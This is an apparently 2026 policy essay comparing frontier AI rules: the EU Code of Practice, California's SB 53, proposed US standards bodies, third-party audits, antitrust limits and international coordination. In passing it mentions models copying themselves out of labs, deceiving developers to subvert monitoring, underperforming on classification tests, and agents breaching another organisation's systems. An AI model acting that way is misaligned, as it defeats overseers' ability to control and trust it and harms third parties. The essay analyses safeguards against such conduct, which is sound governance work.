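The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them requires a lab to use a specific alignment or control technique. These laws mostly require companies to assess severe risks, choose safeguards and explain those choices to a regulator or the public. A shared standard could be more detailed, but it is hard to decide who should write it. The labs know their own systems best, but they also have the most to lose from a demanding rule.

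### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. These companies must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can do so.

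Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs is presumed to comply with the Act, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Other companies have to show compliance in another way. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories and notes that Meta declined.

The Code requires a state-of-the-art safety framework and evaluations that are at least state of the art. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. A lab therefore can't defend a weak evaluation by showing that its competitors' evaluations are equally weak. But the forefront changes quickly, and a lab and an inspector could disagree for months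 about what counts as the forefront.

For safeguards, the Code asks only that they be "appropriate" and hold up against deliberate attacks. It gives these examples:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
- changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse some requests
- giving access in stages, starting with vetted users
- offering tools that help other people reduce the risks
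- methods that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour
- methods that make groups of AI agents safer, such as ways to identify a model
- emerging methods, such as making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent or stopping a model from subverting its other safeguards

A lab can choose from this list or use something else. The Code mentions the chain of thought in two other places. Under data filtering, it mentions removing data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable models, "if available". This last provision is the firmest of the three, but it helps outsiders study a model and doesn't require the lab to monitor it. That condition also means a lab could switch to a design without readable reasoning and still comply.

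The Code is more specific about security. Labs that sign it agree to protect unreleased model weights from insiders, including models that might copy themselves out of the lab's systems. The Code lists sandboxes as one measure for doing this. This is the closest any of the four jurisdictions comes to requiring a control technique, though a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

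The Code also requires signatories to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. Future of Life Institute (2025) compares company frameworks with these requirements. An inspector could check whether a company meets both, though the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

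Martino Lena's main criticism is that the Code leaves many such judgements to the companies. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra was capable of, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but a lab that counted refusals as failures would report a less dangerous model from the same results. Martino Lena wants the EU to publish a list of such choices and make companies explain what they chose in each case.

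The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the Act, those measures can include withdrawing a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a signatory stopped monitoring the agents it sells in Europe. The AI Office could ask for the risk assessment behind that decision, test the agents and press the company to restore a safeguard. But it could not cite a clause requiring monitoring, so the two would argue about whether the remaining safeguards were appropriate.

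### California's law and its followers

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and use of outside assessors. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. To meet this last requirement, a lab could describe live monitoring, a sandbox or something less specific.

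Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law does not require companies to have a monitor, and a company without one would be less likely to notice the deception.

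California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, whereas a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. The California penalty alone would rarely make an expensive safeguard worth building, though the threat of bad publicity might matter more.

There is a reasonable case for such a light law. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that later policies can use. The dilemma has eased since the law passed in 2025, because the incidents of 2026 provided some of the missing evidence, at least for basic containment.

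New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* adds whistleblower protections to that list. New York sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours for companies to report an incident.

These laws could still give a shared standard some legal effect. California's SB 53 requires a company to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a respected body published a monitoring standard, a company would have to address it in its framework. The company could explain that it had chosen not to follow the standard, but any promise to follow it would become enforceable. The EU Act lets companies rely on a code of practice only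 until the EU adopts a harmonised standard. In both places, someone could write a detailed standard without waiting for a new law.

### The bodies that could write it

The newest candidate is still being planned. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and says it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. OpenAI had already confirmed on the record that it was working with other labs on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

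Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

李 lists four planned tasks for the Standards Authority: supporting outside tests before deployment, setting rules for reporting incidents, specifying how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. The third comes closest to writing a minimum standard, because many of those commitments are too vague to check. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself.

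The labs' plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The labs' plan has no such agency behind it, and Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers are undefined, so a lab that disliked a rule could presumably leave.

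The Frontier Model Forum already exists and has similar members, but it only advises. In November, it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale with the system that security staff use to rate software flaws. Jailbreaks are rated by how much dangerous capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A similar scale for incidents in which a model exceeds its limits would fill one of the gaps that the US agencies left in their October practices. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* suggested earlier that either the Forum or NIST, the US standards agency, write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier labs.

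NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. AI Governance Handbook notes that CAISI has no legal authority to compel a test. Center for a New American Security (2025) found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government was "playing catch-up". According to 李, some of the people planning the Standards Authority also doubt that CAISI has the resources for the testing that frontier models now need. However, these planners work with the companies that would otherwise do the testing.

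The UK's AI Security Institute has a strong record of publishing difficult findings, including about its own mistakes, but it also depends on companies' cooperation. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Government bodies can also keep useful work secret, and outsiders can't check whether a lab follows a standard that hasn't been published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it.

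International standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), have experience writing rules that inspectors in many countries can apply. Their process is deliberately slow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes international standards as consensus documents that record practices built up over decades and are reviewed every few years. This pace suits rules about responsibilities and record keeping, which change slowly, but it suits monitoring badly, since OpenAI's reassuring finding about models' control over their reasoning weakened within nine months.

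| Body | Powers | Expertise | Speed | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undefined | Direct access to the founding labs' staff and experience | Potentially fast | The labs would write rules for themselves and their rivals |
| Frontier Model Forum | None over members | Strong on members' current practice | Months | Members fund it and can block what they dislike |
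| NIST and CAISI | Can publish guidance; can't compel tests | Strong in cybersecurity; less direct knowledge of labs | Months | The government wants US companies to lead |
| UK AI Security Institute | Can publish guidance; depends on access | Has tested several companies' models for three years | Months | Needs companies' goodwill to get models |
| International standards organisations | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Strong in management and auditing | Years | Large companies can afford to send more delegates |

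The entries on conflicts are partly judgements about incentives, and there is no evidence that UK AISI has softened a finding to keep its access. Even so, no body in the table combines detailed knowledge of the labs with the power to bind them. The most promising arrangement is probably for lab staff and outside researchers to draft the tests and for a government agency to approve, amend or reject them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with FINRA's rules. The agency would need enough experts of its own to tell when a draft was too weak.

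### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI set out its position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which calls for pursuing mandatory national rules, voluntary industry standards and compatible international standards at the same time. The international standards would cover how to measure capabilities, manage risk, preserve human control, and decide when development should slow or stop. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argues that the US must first set credible standards at home if it wants to lead.

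Lehane is most specific about monitoring, calling it the most urgent place to start. Developers would have a duty to monitor for misaligned behaviour and to demonstrate that their safeguards work. This goes further than any current law, because a lab would need a monitor to comply. Lehane doesn't propose thresholds for recall, false-alarm rate or coverage, so Lab A from the earlier example might still pass with its weak monitor. OpenAI was already building such a system, and a rule based on it would cost the company less than it would cost competitors.

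Lehane also supports a duty to notify another organisation promptly if a model breaks through that organisation's security without permission and accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or information. Such a rule would have helped Hugging Face in July, although OpenAI could not have notified it before finding out what its own agents had done.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His first essay, in September, called on companies to coordinate testing and auditing, although The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly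 Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* found that the three labs had already started talking.

The 60-day waiting period would be unusually easy to check, because an inspector would need little more than the dates in the lab's records. It would give testers time to find problems, and it would still be useful if it became impossible to monitor models by reading their reasoning. But a lab could spend the 60 days on paperwork and then proceed with an unsafe model. Enforcing the other requirements would depend on the power to block training, and whoever held that power would need criteria for using it.

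*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases its proposal on how the US handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards that each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The document doesn't name its author or publisher, so it is hard to tell how much political support it has.

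Federal examiners would work inside the leading labs, with full access to facilities and models, and review safeguards while a model is still in development. For military and intelligence uses, companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

Of the three proposals, this one is most like a minimum standard, since each level would have its own required safeguards. It is also the most technically ambitious. Biosafety levels work because scientists know roughly how each pathogen spreads, and a pathogen doesn't change category halfway through an experiment. A model, however, can gain a dangerous ability during a training run, and it may perform worse in the test meant to classify it. Six months might be enough to write sensible rules for isolation and record keeping, but probably not to decide how monitorable a model at each level has to be.

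Congress has several drafts of its own. The FRONTIER Act would still let companies write their own frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements and pass an annual independent audit, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A federal official could add requirements without a new law. Senators have also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

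Under a duty of care, someone would have to decide what counts as reasonable, as in the tugboat case. With a published standard, the government could ask why a lab had omitted a listed safeguard, and a lab that had followed the list could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. But a court or regulator might accept that compliance as proof even when the lab knew its model needed more safeguards.

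### How outsiders could check compliance

A rule that a monitor must catch 90% of planted violations needs a reliable audit to check compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company.

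AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 gives auditors more unpublished information and relies less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues think the leading labs should aim for AAL-2 soon, but they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

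For the monitoring rule, for example, an AAL-1 auditor might plant violations in a copy of the monitor provided by the lab, measure the share it catches, and accept the lab's word that the same monitor covers all its agents. An AAL-2 auditor might also compare the monitor's records with the lab's records of computer use and interview the staff who answer alerts. Only the AAL-2 audit would be likely to find a gap in coverage like the one OpenAI had in July. Neither audit could rule out that a lab had deliberately kept a separate set of computers out of the records.

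Audits also go out of date. Rein and Kaufman's review of OpenAI's monitoring described a system that OpenAI was already replacing. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, new checks after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks of whatever changes fast. On that view, the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act is too infrequent by itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so a yearly audit could miss a generation of models.

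Auditors have their own conflicts of interest, because the company they examine usually pays them. Suppose a lab's safeguards are inadequate and each auditor has a 30% chance of passing them anyway. If the lab can quietly try three auditors and publish the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 66%. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent this, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and labs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

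The planned Standards Authority would also accredit auditors. If it did so without government oversight, the labs would have a say in who could examine them. That seems a worse conflict than their writing the rules, because anyone who reads a weak rule can at least see that it is weak. California's legislature has passed two bills, both supported by OpenAI, that offer another way to oversee auditors. Lehane says SB 813 creates a process for designating qualified, independent assessors and AB 1405 sets registration and independence requirements for AI auditors.

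Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal examiners to check that every developer follows binding standards. Under its August blueprint, accredited private firms could assist only once there was a market strong enough to resist capture (ARI, 2026). Government examiners don't depend on a lab for their income, but they are expensive to recruit because labs pay so well. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private auditors and have a congressional watchdog report each year on whether they had stayed independent, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

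### Capture by the largest labs

Labs that help write a standard may shape it to suit themselves, either by leaving out requirements they find inconvenient or by including expensive ones that they already meet and smaller rivals don't. Critics have raised both worries. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

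Both worries are reasonable. Government approval and public drafts help prevent a standard that is too weak. Requiring a measured result where possible helps prevent one that is needlessly expensive, because a smaller lab can then use a cheaper method. A drafter can also ask whether a requirement would have stopped a known incident. The rule that monitors must run during evaluations would have, regardless of which company suggested it.

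### Antitrust limits on agreements

Competition law restricts what rival companies can agree among themselves, and US courts have applied it to safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its model electrical code, and they won the vote by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that the standard-setting process did not make them immune from antitrust law. Ten years earlier, the Court had rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because low bids endangered the public.

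These cases don't prevent labs from writing a standard. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a 2004 law reduces the damages that a standards organisation can face if it follows an open, balanced process and notifies the authorities. That protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. A body whose three founding members set rules for rivals that had no vote would take a considerable legal risk.

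The antitrust risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to store records where agents can't alter them barely affects competition, but agreeing not to train a larger model before June limits what the companies can sell. A court might treat that like any other agreement to restrict output, whatever the motive. Pauses and capability limits are therefore much safer legally when a law requires them than when companies agree to them privately.

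### The burden on smaller developers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Safeguards and audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $20 billion and 10% at one that earned $200 million. Lehane proposes limiting the rules to the handful of well-resourced labs that develop the most capable systems. SB 53's revenue threshold has a similar effect.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A small, well-funded company could train a very capable model before selling anything. Capability is a better trigger, and Brundage and colleagues use it when they define "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition covers many more companies than Lehane's "handful", and given how fast models have improved, a system a year behind may be far less dangerous than the leading one. A standard could require the cheap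 practices from all these companies and reserve the expensive ones for the most capable models.

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the Standards Authority's first round of assessments but could come under its rules later, and that some people fear these developers would have little part in writing the rules. Giving them seats before the rules apply to them would be fairer and would also reduce the antitrust risk.

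Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and that a single federal law should override them. In its letter, ARI argues that Congress should set a floor and let states go further. The three state laws are similar enough that the patchwork is not yet very costly for frontier labs, which are large companies with legal departments. The objection would be stronger if states began to require different monitors or tests.

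### Labs abroad

A US standard would not bind DeepSeek, and labs that follow it might fall behind labs that don't. Governments can regulate foreign companies to some extent by setting conditions for selling in their markets. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. But it gives the AI Office little power over a lab that stays out of Europe, and a recall cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded.

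China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is also developing guidance. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes guarding against loss of control among its principles, and has guidelines for developing models and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It is the third version in three years, so at least one standards committee can revise its guidance faster than the international organisations do. Like Lehane's post, the preface warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can anticipate or control.

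Stan reports that the EU and 21 countries asked on 22 September for international oversight of the most advanced AI. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council. Checking compliance will be harder than agreeing on principles. To check a monitoring rule, inspectors need to see a lab's records and test its unreleased models, and neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors do that soon. The first international rules may therefore have to cover things a lab can demonstrate without giving inspectors that access, such as notifying the victims of an incident or publishing results on a shared test.
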